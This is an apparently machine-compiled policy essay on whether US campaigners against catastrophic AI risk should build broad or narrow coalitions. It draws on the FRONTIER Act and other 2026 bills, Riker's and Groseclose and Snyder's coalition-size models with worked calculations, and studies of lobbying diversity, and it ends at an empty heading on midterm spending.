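# Broad and narrow coalitions for reducing catastrophic AI risk: gains and costs

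## The choice between a broad and a narrow coalition

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either through misuse or through the systems' own behaviour. A fairly small group of campaigners in the United States wants laws to reduce it. Many more Americans are uneasy about AI for other reasons, such as jobs, children, electricity bills and the power of large companies, and the campaigners have to decide whether to ally with them. A coalition is a set of organisations or factions that coordinate on a shared political aim but remain separate. A broad coalition includes partners whose main concern is something other than catastrophic risk, and usually adopts some of their demands. A narrow one keeps to partners, demands and messages that directly concern catastrophic risk.

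### The campaigners, their bills and the missing votes

Most of the campaigners come from a research community that for years preferred private meetings and long technical essays to public argument. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article that argues for wider alliances, describes the field as entangled with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by quantitative reasoning and that sent a lot of talent and money into early AI safety research. Street protests are new and small. The Stop the AI Race rally outside the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did much to shape the debate on extinction risk, turned to the general public only recently, with a book and a meeting with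 Senator Bernie Sanders.

Money is less of a problem. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for AI developers. The nonprofit's network also runs super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The laws these people want range from disclosure requirements to a halt in development. The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers the most capable models, known as frontier models, and places greater duties on larger developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), those duties include model cards (public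 descriptions of a system), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Two other bills are narrower. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. The other, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Groups such as PauseAI go further and want companies to stop building more powerful systems, at least for a time.

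The FRONTIER Act also divides its natural supporters because it would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years. These include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but not child-safety laws, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group was already complaining in June, when the plan was still a draft, that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

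None of these bills had enough votes to pass in the autumn of 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no bill had a critical mass of support. President Trump was calling the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that no committee action was possible before the November election. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the floor. The House did pass a different kind of AI measure that same week, a bill to make state regulators consider charging data centers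 the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press story carried by Saxena's outlet.

Voters dislike where AI is going, but in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked extinction risk last among its AI concerns. A legislator who wants to please worried voters has easier ways to do it than creating an audit regime for a handful of laboratories. A federal law also needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Overriding state laws may win over some members who want a single national rule, but it puts off others. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes it if the federal standard is too weak.

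### Three kinds of breadth

A campaign can be broad or narrow in its membership, its demands and its message, and it can be broad in one of these while narrow in another. People argue about broad and narrow coalitions as if all three were a single choice.

The clearest case of a coalition with wide membership and a single demand is the one that opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a large budget bill. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the same guide, lists Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the winning side with Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Hawley and Rand Paul. They agree on very little, but they could oppose the moratorium without settling what AI law should look like.

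A coalition can reduce its demands while still seeking new members. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, before its sponsors made it a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Trahan promoted this smaller bill at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, where both Bannon and Sanders appeared.

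The third dimension is message, which is the easiest to change. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, says that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners have to take "side roads" to get there, by talking to parents about their children and to neighbours about the data center behind the school. A group could broaden its message in this way with only a dozen members and one demand. It could also sign up three unions, adopt none of their demands and keep talking about loss of control.

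The three kinds of breadth have different drawbacks, so an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the others. A new demand takes up bargaining time and room in a bill. A new member brings a reputation, good or bad. A wider message may leave listeners unsure what the campaign wants.

### Six factions

The most convenient guide to possible partners and opponents is by Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute. Its November 2026 edition sorts AI politics into six factions. This is one observer's classification, and some organisations would fit in two factions or none.

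The Tech Right expects abundance from AI. It believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants one federal law to preempt state laws. Its money comes from venture capitalists, mainly Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who fund the super PAC network Leading the Future.

The catastrophic-risk campaign is based in the AI Safety faction, which holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading laboratories need binding rules now, and that both parties must treat the issue as their own. The faction is divided between purists around Yudkowsky, who want to shut development down, and a more accommodating wing around Anthropic and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Some members see Anthropic as the faction's best hope, while others consider it hypocritical.

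AI Ethics focuses on harms that AI systems already cause, especially bias and discrimination. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace the public dispute between this community and AI Safety to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training frontier systems for at least six months. Ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected present ones. Bristow and colleagues nonetheless describe the two communities as overlapping. According to Gage, the AI Ethics faction has influence but spends nothing on elections.

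AI Populists care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. Their supporters include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The Populists want to make the industry's political money a liability for the candidates it supports. They treat job loss, surveillance and deepfakes as real harms, and also as ways to organise people around larger demands about wealth and power. Many, but not all, favour a moratorium on data centers.

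MAGA Populists are the part of Trump's base that distrusts the industry. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, they worry about displaced workers, power in the hands of a tiny elite, and damage to families and local communities. Their proposals are sometimes vague, but include limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data center construction. Hawley is a prominent spokesman for the group.

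Pragmatists, the sixth group, work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Gage records the least about them, but anyone who wants a statute passed will have to deal with them.

Three of the six factions (the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists) spent heavily in the 2026 midterm elections, with very uneven results. The AI Safety faction has three potential partners, AI Ethics and the two populist factions, but they use the same terms to mean different things. By Gage's account, "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, bias and discrimination to AI Ethics, and child protection to the MAGA side, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for companies trying to write their own rules. "Accountability" means testing models to one group and antitrust cases to another. Factions are also divided internally, so an alliance with "labor" would really be with particular unions.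 Building-trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while two unions of teachers and professors fund a populist super PAC, and the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation, has not united its members behind a single position on AI.

### The case for each, and a way to compare them

The case for a broad coalition starts from the AI safety movement's weakness. Alex McCoy, who heads outreach to the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies that have power of their own. McCoy argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If the public ranks extinction risk last among its concerns, the issue may need to be paired with others to get onto the agenda at all. Potential partners'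 concerns are also close to those of AI safety. Someone who resents a few executives for remaking society without consent could easily come to object that those executives are building systems they cannot control. Years of private persuasion by experts have not produced a federal law. Still, according to the Transformer article, no hard numbers show that a more varied movement would pass laws more easily.

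Advocates of a narrow coalition doubt that the laws a broad one wants would lower the risk. An age limit for chatbots or a county ban on data centers could pass and satisfy most of a broad alliance without reducing the danger from the most capable models. Partners also bring their own disputes. Child-safety groups, for instance, agree that companies should answer for harm but disagree about age checks. Some want Congress to require them, while civil-liberties groups call them an identity checkpoint on the internet. Campaigners who rely mainly on their standing as experts would weaken it by joining such disputes. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, fears that more popular causes would take over the movement, and prefers separate organisations for separate constituencies.

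Supporters of breadth are mostly talking about the chance of passing a law, and supporters of focus about what the law would do. A simple accounting rule puts both on one scale:

value of a strategy = (chance that a law passes) × (share of the wanted risk reduction that survives in it) − side costs

In a hypothetical case, a narrow coalition has a 10% chance of passing a full-strength law, and a broad coalition has a 30% chance of passing a law that keeps half the wanted risk reduction. The narrow strategy is worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and the broad one is worth 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the broad strategy is better before counting other drawbacks. The two would be equal if the broad coalition's law kept one third of the risk reduction, because 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10. In general, the break-even share is the narrow coalition's chance of success divided by the broad coalition's. If broadening the coalition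 only doubled the chance of success, the law would have to keep half the risk reduction to break even.

Side costs are the strategy's other losses to the cause, such as credibility or staff time, measured in the same unit (1 is all of the risk reduction wanted). In the example, the broad strategy leads by only 0.05, so the narrow one ranks higher if the broad one has more than 0.05 in extra side costs.

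The surviving share depends on which provisions are lost, since losing even one could remove most of a bill's value. A rival draft that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 requires outside evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act does, but drops the licensing and standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Preemption can also reduce the gain from a federal law. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that the state laws it overrides were already providing a tenth of the desired risk reduction. The gain from the half-strength law then drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the value of pursuing it from 0.15 to 0.12.

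The rule's largest omission is how one bill affects the next. Hashim argues that a weak law can forestall a stronger one: under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and with state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could tighten the requirements. Trahan, by contrast, says the FRONTIER Act should "just be the start", and its preemption clause would at least lapse after three years. The rule also ignores delay, so a law passed in 2027 counts the same as one passed in 2032, and it leaves out what a broad bill does for workers or children, which many members of a broad coalition would consider the bill's purpose. Nobody can estimate the chance of a federal AI law to within a few percentage points, and in the worked example an error of that size, combined with a modest misjudgement of what survives, is enough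 to change the answer.

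## How many supporters a coalition needs

The accounting rule treats the chance that a law passes as a given, but that chance depends partly on how many votes a campaign collects. A campaign may not benefit from collecting more votes than it needs, because every extra supporter wants something in return. Political scientists have two well-known but conflicting answers. William Riker concluded in 1962 that coalitions will be just large enough to win, while Tim Groseclose and James Snyder concluded in 1996 that a much larger coalition is often cheaper. They made different assumptions about the prize and about what the losing side can do.

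### Riker's size principle

Riker, an American political scientist, built *The Theory of Political Coalitions* on the mathematics of games with many players. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, lists Riker's assumptions. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. Players can make side payments, sharing out the winnings to attract partners. They are rational, which for Riker meant that they want to win and prefer the larger payoff, and they have perfect information. Riker argued that under those conditions only minimal winning coalitions form, which are coalitions that would lose if any one member left. For real politics, he made the looser claim that people create coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

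An oversized coalition has more members than it needs to win, so at least one could leave without changing the result. That member still takes a share of the winnings, which the others could divide among themselves if they expelled it. With perfect information, they know exactly when they can expel a member and still win, so they continue until losing one more would mean defeat.

Suppose five factions have one vote each, and the winning side divides a prize of 100 equally. Three factions are enough to win, and each gets 33.3. If a fourth joins, each gets 25. The fourth vote does not change the outcome, so any three of the four can drop the other and gain 8.3 each. They cannot drop another, because two factions would lose and get nothing. In the strict zero-sum version, an alliance of all five gets nothing, because nobody is left to take from.

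The conclusion depends on how a coalition's winnings change as it grows. If they shrink or stay level once it has a majority, the smallest winning size is the only stable one. Riker also considered winnings that rise with size and then fall, in which case only the sizes beyond the peak are unstable. Damiani considers the proof more verbal than rigorous. The economist Martin Shubik, who reviewed the manuscript for Yale University Press, recommended publication but thought Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum assumption. Shubik argued that pure conflict describes only a limited period of a political relationship that may continue indefinitely. Three partners who drop a faction today may need its vote next year.

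### What supporters of a safety law have to share

The main benefit of a safety law, unlike a prize of 100, does not have to be divided among its supporters. If an audit regime makes a catastrophe less likely, it protects a fourth supporter, and even the people who voted against it, without reducing the protection of the first three. Nobody gains by expelling the fourth supporter, so the size principle does not apply to this part of the payoff.

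However, some of the things coalition members want, such as credit and money, have to be divided among them. A legislator who can claim to have written the first federal law on frontier AI gets more credit than one of forty co-authors. A grantmaker with a fixed budget gives each of four organisations less than it would give each of three.

Control of a bill's text may matter most. A bill either overrides state laws or leaves them alone, and each partner with a say over that clause reduces everyone else's say. Riker's historical evidence is mostly about coalitions with too many partners sharing influence. After the War of 1812, the Federalist Party virtually disappeared and nearly every American politician was a Democratic-Republican. The party held so many conflicting interests that it could satisfy none of them. After Andrew Jackson became president in 1829, he drove some members out and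 picked fights with others, which Riker read as an attempt to cut an oversized coalition down to a useful size. Riker chose these episodes himself, and they are too fragmentary to test his theory. But they do suggest why a campaign might want as many votes as possible for a safety law while limiting the number of people who draft it.

### Groseclose and Snyder's surplus votes

In Riker's model, a winning coalition faces no further challenge. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) lets the opponents respond. In its model, two rivals compete for votes in a legislature. One wants a new law and makes its offers first. The other defends the status quo, sees those offers and then tries to buy back enough votes to defeat the bill. The offers can stand for campaign money, favours or any other use of resources to influence a legislator. Each legislator takes the better deal after allowing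 for their own view of the bill.

Suppose a legislature has 101 members who are indifferent to a bill, and an opponent is willing to spend up to W to defeat it. The campaign for the bill needs 51 votes. If it recruits exactly 51 members, the opponent has to win back only one of them and can spend all of W on that person. Nobody knows in advance who it will be, so the campaign has to offer W to each of the 51, for a total of 51W.

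Now add one surplus vote. The opponent must win back two members, and W has to cover both. An offer of W/2 to each member is enough to deter it (strictly, a shade more, to break the tie). The campaign pays 52 people half as much, and the total drops to 26W. In general, with k members beyond the needed 51, the opponent must win back k + 1. Each member therefore has to receive W/(k + 1), and the campaign's total cost is

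(51 + k) × W/(k + 1)

| Votes for the bill | Votes the opponent must win back | Offer to each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 52 | 2 | W/2 | 26W |
| 55 | 5 | W/5 | 11W |
| 60 | 10 | W/10 | 6W |
| 75 | 25 | W/25 | 3W |
| 101 | 51 | W/51 | about 2W |

Buying unanimous support costs about a twenty-fifth as much as buying a bare majority. In a bare majority, any one member can defeat the bill by switching sides, so the campaign has to protect each of them against the opponent's entire budget. Surplus members force the opponent to spread that budget across several votes. The offers also have to be equal, because the opponent will look for the cheapest votes, and overpaying one member doesn't protect the others.

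Most of the saving comes from the first few surplus votes. The formula equals W + 50W/(k + 1), so the first surplus vote saves 25W and the fiftieth only about 0.02W. The cost never falls as low as W. Even with every member on its side, a campaign that relies on inducements alone has to spend nearly twice as much as its opponent.

### Strong views and the order of moves

Few legislators are indifferent to everything. Suppose that all 101 members dislike the bill, and that each needs a payment of v merely to become neutral. The campaign now pays every recruit v on top of the protection against the opponent:

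(51 + k) × (W/(k + 1) + v)

An extra member still makes the others cheaper to protect, but costs v to bring in. If v is half of W, the cheapest coalition has 60 members and costs 36W, against 76.5W for a bare majority and 52.5W for unanimity. Unanimity is cheapest only if v is below about 2% of W, so fairly mild dislike is enough to rule it out. A bare majority, which was Riker's result, is cheapest only if v is more than 25 times W, which would take very strong dislike.

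The campaign need not pay members who already value the bill at more than the opponent could afford to offer them. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that this complication made one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for bare majorities wrong. In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the error and repaired the result by assuming that the winner leaves some of its coalition unpaid.

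The order of moves matters a great deal. If the opponent has to commit first and the campaign has the last word, the campaign can look at the offers on the table and outbid them for the 51 cheapest members. Nobody can attack afterwards, so surplus votes would be wasted. (If the opponent's offers are too high to beat, the campaign gives up.)

Groseclose and Snyder thought that reformers would usually have to make their offers first, because a proposal has to beat the status quo and its defenders can wait to see those offers. Other economists found this artificial, since two lobbies can approach the same legislator at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, worked out what happens with three legislators and simultaneous offers. When the legislators are nearly indifferent, the reformers' average coalition falls from three to 2.25. If the legislators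 dislike the proposal more, it shrinks to the bare majority of two. Surplus votes are still useful when neither side moves last, but less useful than when the defenders do.

### Defections, sixty votes and the years after passage

Riker saw that poor information makes coalitions larger. In his example, two loyal blocs of 48 players compete for five uncommitted players, and each bloc needs three of them to reach 51. Riker argued that leaders who cannot tell whom the other side has recruited will make offers to four or five. Damiani points out that Riker never explained why a leader would not make a better offer to three instead.

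A few extra pledges can greatly improve a coalition's chance of winning when some pledges may not hold. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and each pledged legislator is 95% likely to vote as promised, independently of the others. With exactly 51 pledges, the chance that all of them hold is only 7%. With 55 pledges, the chance that at least 51 hold is 86%, and with 58 it is 99%.

Real defections are not independent, though. A veteran Republican staffer quoted by the Niskanen Center found it hard to tell what would win eight Democrats from what would win thirty, because "Members tend to go in groups." A few spare votes give little protection if a party leader can take away twenty at once. Bloc voting may also give a bill's sponsors a large surplus they had not planned.

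Most bills in the Senate need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate (and 67 if the president vetoes them), so the opponent can block a bill by reducing its support to 59. If senators are indifferent, protecting a coalition of exactly 60 costs 60W. Protecting a coalition of 70, which has ten votes to spare, costs 6.4W, and protecting a unanimous one costs 2.4W. If 51 votes were enough, protecting the coalition of 70 would cost 3.5W.

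Supporters still need votes after a law passes. The law is easier to defend than it was to pass, because opponents need 60 Senate votes to repeal it. But Congress has to keep voting for money to enforce it, and some provisions expire, such as the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws. A coalition of 66 senators could lose six seats in an election and still have the 60 votes needed to end debate on a renewal.

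### Evidence from cabinets, a laboratory and Congress

Riker's theory should fit coalition cabinets well, because parties divide a roughly fixed number of ministries. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) classified 698 cabinets in 20 countries between 1945 and 2021. Minimal winning coalitions made up 28.5% and oversized coalitions 31%. The rest were single-party majorities (16.5%) and minority governments of one or more parties (about 24%). An earlier study of 17 countries by Mitchell and Nyblade put the minimal winning share at 30.5%.

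Slightly fewer than half of the majority coalitions were the size that Riker predicted. Nearly 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany were minimal winning coalitions, but Switzerland has never had one. Improta takes the totals as a sign that parties care about policy as well as posts, and notes that Riker could have explained the surplus partners by poor information. That explanation could fit almost any result, so the looser version of the size principle is very hard to refute.

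Data on cabinets are of little use for testing Groseclose and Snyder's model, which requires a rival who can bid for votes. Fehrler and Schneider ran a laboratory experiment in Zurich that included such a rival. In the version with sequential offers, 82 students took turns as the two lobbies, bidding for seven computer-run legislators who voted for whichever side left them better off. Four votes made a bare majority. The first lobby wanted change and valued a win at 300 points. The researchers varied how much a win was worth to the second lobby and how much the legislators disliked change. The average coalition sizes below cover only the rounds that the first lobby won.

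| Value of winning to second lobby | Legislators' dislike of change | Predicted coalition | Average winning coalition | First lobby's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 12 | 19.5 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 60 | 19.5 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |
| 180 | 19.5 | none affordable | none | 0% |

The students did buy surplus votes, and the winners bought more of them when the opponent had more to spend. But they were less precise than the theory, buying too few votes when unanimity was cheapest and too many when a bare majority was. They also often lost in situations where a perfect player would always win, and in the fourth row about a third of them made no offers at all. When Fehrler and Schneider had both lobbies bid at the same time, winning coalitions in the first four settings still averaged between 4.9 and 5.8 votes. Because the defenders no longer had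 the last word, the lobby that wanted change won more often in every setting, and even in the last one it won 47.5% of the time.

The legislators in this experiment were students with a few dozen francs at stake and no voters, parties or convictions to consider. The record of Congress is more realistic but harder to interpret. According to the University of Maryland, the political scientists Frances Lee and James Curry followed 254 priorities of congressional majority parties over about thirty years. Only ten, or 4%, ended in clear success without support from the minority party's members and top leaders. The 254 include priorities that failed, so this does not mean that 96% of successes were bipartisan. But according to the Niskanen Center, roughly 90% of laws pass the House with the support of majorities of both parties, and party-line laws are no more common than in the 1970s.

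Those figures do not suggest that lawmakers stop recruiting at the bare minimum, but neither do they show that Groseclose and Snyder's explanation for large majorities is right. Senate rules, party leaders who negotiate for whole blocs, and bills that hardly anyone opposes would all produce large majorities even if no rival tried to buy back votes.

### AI bills and a well-funded opponent

The sponsors of an AI safety bill are in much the position that Groseclose and Snyder described. They have to publish a text and gather votes for it, and companies that dislike it can then decide whom to lobby. Those companies' super PACs can also reward or punish members at the next election. The sponsors would therefore be safer with more than a bare majority.

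In the model, W is the amount opponents would spend to defeat a particular bill, not their total wealth. A company might spend little to avoid publishing model cards and a great deal to avoid a halt in development, so a stronger bill needs a larger and more committed coalition. Weakening a bill preserves less of its risk reduction but also gives opponents less reason to fight it, and a comparison of broad and narrow strategies should include both effects. The industry is also divided. Anthropic has funded part of the campaign for binding rules, and the opposition's budget is smaller than it would be if every large developer opposed them.

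Even so, the campaigners are unlikely to win a bidding war. If legislators were indifferent to the bill, campaigners would need about twice the opponents' budget to hold a simple majority, and more to hold 60 senators. In the laboratory, the first lobby never won against the richest opponent when that opponent could respond. Campaigners can instead find legislators who have their own reasons to support the bill, such as conviction or fear of their voters. To break such a coalition, the opponent has to pay each defector enough to overcome those reasons.

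This makes the firmness of votes as important as their number. If 70 senators support a bill and each would switch sides for 1 unit of money or favours, the opponent needs eleven of them to bring the total below 60, at a cost of 11 units. If 62 senators support it and each would switch only for 4 units, the opponent needs just three, but they cost 12 units, so the smaller coalition is slightly safer. Having some passionate supporters among the 70 adds limited protection, because the opponent will go after the eleven weakest. A campaign can therefore protect its bill by recruiting more senators or by giving the least committed ones stronger reasons to stay, and a broad alliance is useful to the extent that it does either.

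The AI safety bills now in Congress still lack the votes to pass, so they are far from having surplus supporters. The Senate's lopsided vote against the moratorium does not mean that even 60 senators would support a particular federal rule.

### Surplus votes and surplus groups

Both theories are about people who cast votes, but most members of an advocacy coalition don't have a vote. A campaign with forty organisations may have fewer senators behind it than a campaign with four. Groseclose and Snyder therefore don't prove that an alliance should sign up every group it can, nor does Riker prove that it should stop at the smallest number that could win.

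In a hypothetical case, a safety bill has 57 votes in the Senate and needs 60. A labour federation offers its support in return for a clause on layoffs. Its members matter in several states, and it brings over six senators, while the clause drives away two. The bill now has 61 votes and can pass. Then a second labour group asks for another clause. Its influence is with the same six senators, who already support the bill, so it adds no votes and its clause loses two more. The larger coalition has 59 votes, too few to pass the bill.

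The second group might still be worth having if it made the six senators harder for opponents to win back, or if it could bring in others when the first group's support wavered. Its name on a letter is not enough reason to include it. Before agreeing to a new partner's demand, the campaign has to ask which legislators that partner can win over or keep, and which ones would leave because of the demand.

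## What varied allies add to political influence

A coalition partner can influence lawmakers' votes in two main ways. Its support can reassure them that a proposal is safe to back, especially if the partner would normally be on the other side. It can also bring members, voters and money that the campaign lacks. Political scientists have studied varied coalitions in Congress, in Europe and in federal agencies, but not for AI laws. The November 2026 midterms were a large but messy test of the electoral argument, with groups on several sides of the AI debate spending tens of millions of dollars.

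### What an endorsement tells a lawmaker

Most legislators don't have time to judge an AI bill on its merits, so they look at who supports it. How much they learn depends on the supporter. Suppose a senator thinks a bill is equally likely to be sound or to cause trouble later. An AI safety nonprofit then endorses it. If the nonprofit would endorse 80% of sound bills and 40% of troublesome ones, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the bill is sound rises from 50% to 67%. If a second nonprofit has the same donors and opinions, and always does what the first one does, its endorsement gives the senator no further evidence.

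A business association that dislikes regulation is harder to please. If it would endorse 30% of sound bills but only 3% of troublesome ones, its support alone would raise the chance that the bill is sound to 91%. Adding the first nonprofit's support would raise it to 95%, if the two judge the bill independently. The figures are invented, but they show why one unlikely supporter can count for more than several likely ones who think alike. The senator learns most from a group that would back a sound bill far more often than a troublesome one.

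A campaign weakens this signal when it offers concessions in exchange for support. A union that gets a clause on layoffs may endorse the bill regardless of its audit rules, so the senator learns little about those rules from the endorsement. But the senator still learns that the union won't campaign against the bill.

The second route, power, doesn't depend on surprise. A teachers' union's support for regulation is unsurprising, but the union has members in many districts, and it can give money, send volunteers or work against a legislator at the next election. Some AI groups already make such threats openly. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that the progressive group Guardrails Action told politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. A campaign that wants this kind of power would therefore do better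 with a large, predictable union than with a small conservative church group, whose support might be more useful as a signal.

### Which bills committees take up

The most relevant evidence from Congress is about a bill's first big hurdle, getting a committee to consider it. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) measured interest diversity, the variety of social identities, political causes and industries that a set of organisations represents. A safety nonprofit, a union, a church and a trade association would together have much more of it than fifty AI safety nonprofits, which all represent one cause. Lorenz compared the two sides of a bill by subtracting the opponents' interest diversity from the supporters'.

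Lorenz published the main results as a journal article in 2020 and summarised them in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. The article covers interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were substantially more likely to mark up a bill (debate and amend it) or report it to the full chamber if its supporters were diverse. Other things being equal, larger coalitions did somewhat worse than smaller ones. Campaign contributions from the groups on each side had no detectable association with committee action.

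Lorenz's explanation combines the two routes. Committee time is scarce, and chairs want to use it on bills that could go further. Varied supporters have a more persuasive message, as Robin Phinney argued in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on lobbying over American social policy. They also have ties to many legislators' districts. A chair can therefore take their support as an early sign that a bill is viable.

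This study measures the attention bills receive, which is far short of passage. The eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had gone no further by late September. Lorenz gives two examples that concern passage. The Republicans' 2017 bill to replace the Affordable Care Act failed, and its opponents were much more diverse than its supporters. Their tax bill became law the same year, and its opponents outnumbered its supporters but were less diverse. The party in power backed both bills, but two cases chosen after the fact can only illustrate the idea.

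Coalition diversity was more strongly associated with committee action when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Large but uniform coalitions and big donors had no such advantage. This could matter in 2027, because Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) while Trump remains president. The association was also stronger for bills from the majority party. If the pattern holds, a diverse coalition would help a safety bill more with a Democratic lead sponsor than with a Republican one such as Obernolte.

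### Crowded issues, quiet issues and federal rules

Variety can also hurt a coalition's chances of success. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Junk counted a coalition as successful if it attained its policy preferences, which is closer to what campaigners want than a committee hearing. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on issues that many advocates were working on, but less success on issues that attracted few advocates.

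Junk gives two reasons why diversity helps a coalition more when many groups are fighting over an issue. Policymakers worry more about the political repercussions of a decision without broad support, and the pressure gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences and work efficiently. On a quiet issue, a diverse coalition still takes effort to coordinate and risks its members' reputations, but few policymakers are looking for the signal of broad support it sends.

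An AI bill may contain both kinds of issue. Preemption of state laws attracts companies, governors, unions and child-safety groups. The qualifications of an outside evaluator probably interest far fewer organisations, though they could determine whether an audit is useful. Junk's results suggest that a varied alliance would work better on preemption and a small group of specialists on evaluator qualifications. This extrapolates from five European countries, whose parties and legislatures work differently from those in Washington.

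Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency, which publishes a draft rule, collects comments and then issues a final version. Studies of this process measure changes to the rule's text. Early research on lobbying coalitions in general found either no link or a negative link between coalitions and success. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee reported in 2012 that coalitions did influence federal rules when their members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. Those conditions suit a group of AI experts with a shared view at least as well as a broad alliance.

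Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with a mix of organisation types, but did not favour those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. The much-discussed pairing of Bannon and Sanders in AI politics may therefore have little influence once an agency is implementing a law, perhaps because unelected officials need less political cover.

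Dwidar's related work looks at advocacy for people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. According to PoliSciData's summary, joining a coalition did not by itself predict influence, but organisational diversity and greater financial capacity did. Money did not matter in the same way for committee action in Lorenz's data. Both results can be right, since writing detailed comments takes paid staff and lawyers, while a committee chair looking for viable bills wants something other than detailed comments.

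Business groups seem able to influence regulation without many different kinds of allies. Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. They expected lobbying to work best when different groups agreed. In a summary for LSE (2015), they reported that lobbying, particularly by business, was associated with larger changes to the final rules. An AI company that objects to an incident-reporting rule could therefore have a good chance of changing it without support from a church or a union.

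### Promising bills attract varied supporters

All of these findings are correlations, and they could also arise because groups like to join campaigns that look likely to win. Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argued that groups may put more into a bipartisan coalition because they see bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. If so, coalitions are varied partly because they look likely to win.

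A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all bills are viable, and committees take up 30% of the viable ones and 5% of the rest, regardless of who supports them. Suppose also that 60% of viable bills attract a varied coalition, compared with 20% of the others. Three quarters of the bills with varied coalitions are then viable, and committees take up about 24% of them, compared with 13% of bills without such a coalition. Variety appears to nearly double a bill's chance of being taken up, even though it has no effect in this example.

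Researchers can adjust for a bill's sponsor, party and subject, but they can't observe everything that makes a bill promising. Even the stronger association under divided government fits both explanations. Committee chairs may need the signal more then, as Lorenz argues. Or perhaps only widely acceptable bills can pass then, and those bills attract all sorts of supporters.

If a committee chair takes a coalition's variety as a sign that a bill is acceptable, a campaign can create that sign by recruiting groups that barely care about the bill. Once enough campaigns do this, chairs have good reason to ignore variety. A partner who would normally object, but has read the text and decided not to, is a better signal than ten who added their logos to a letter.

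### The money in the 2026 midterms

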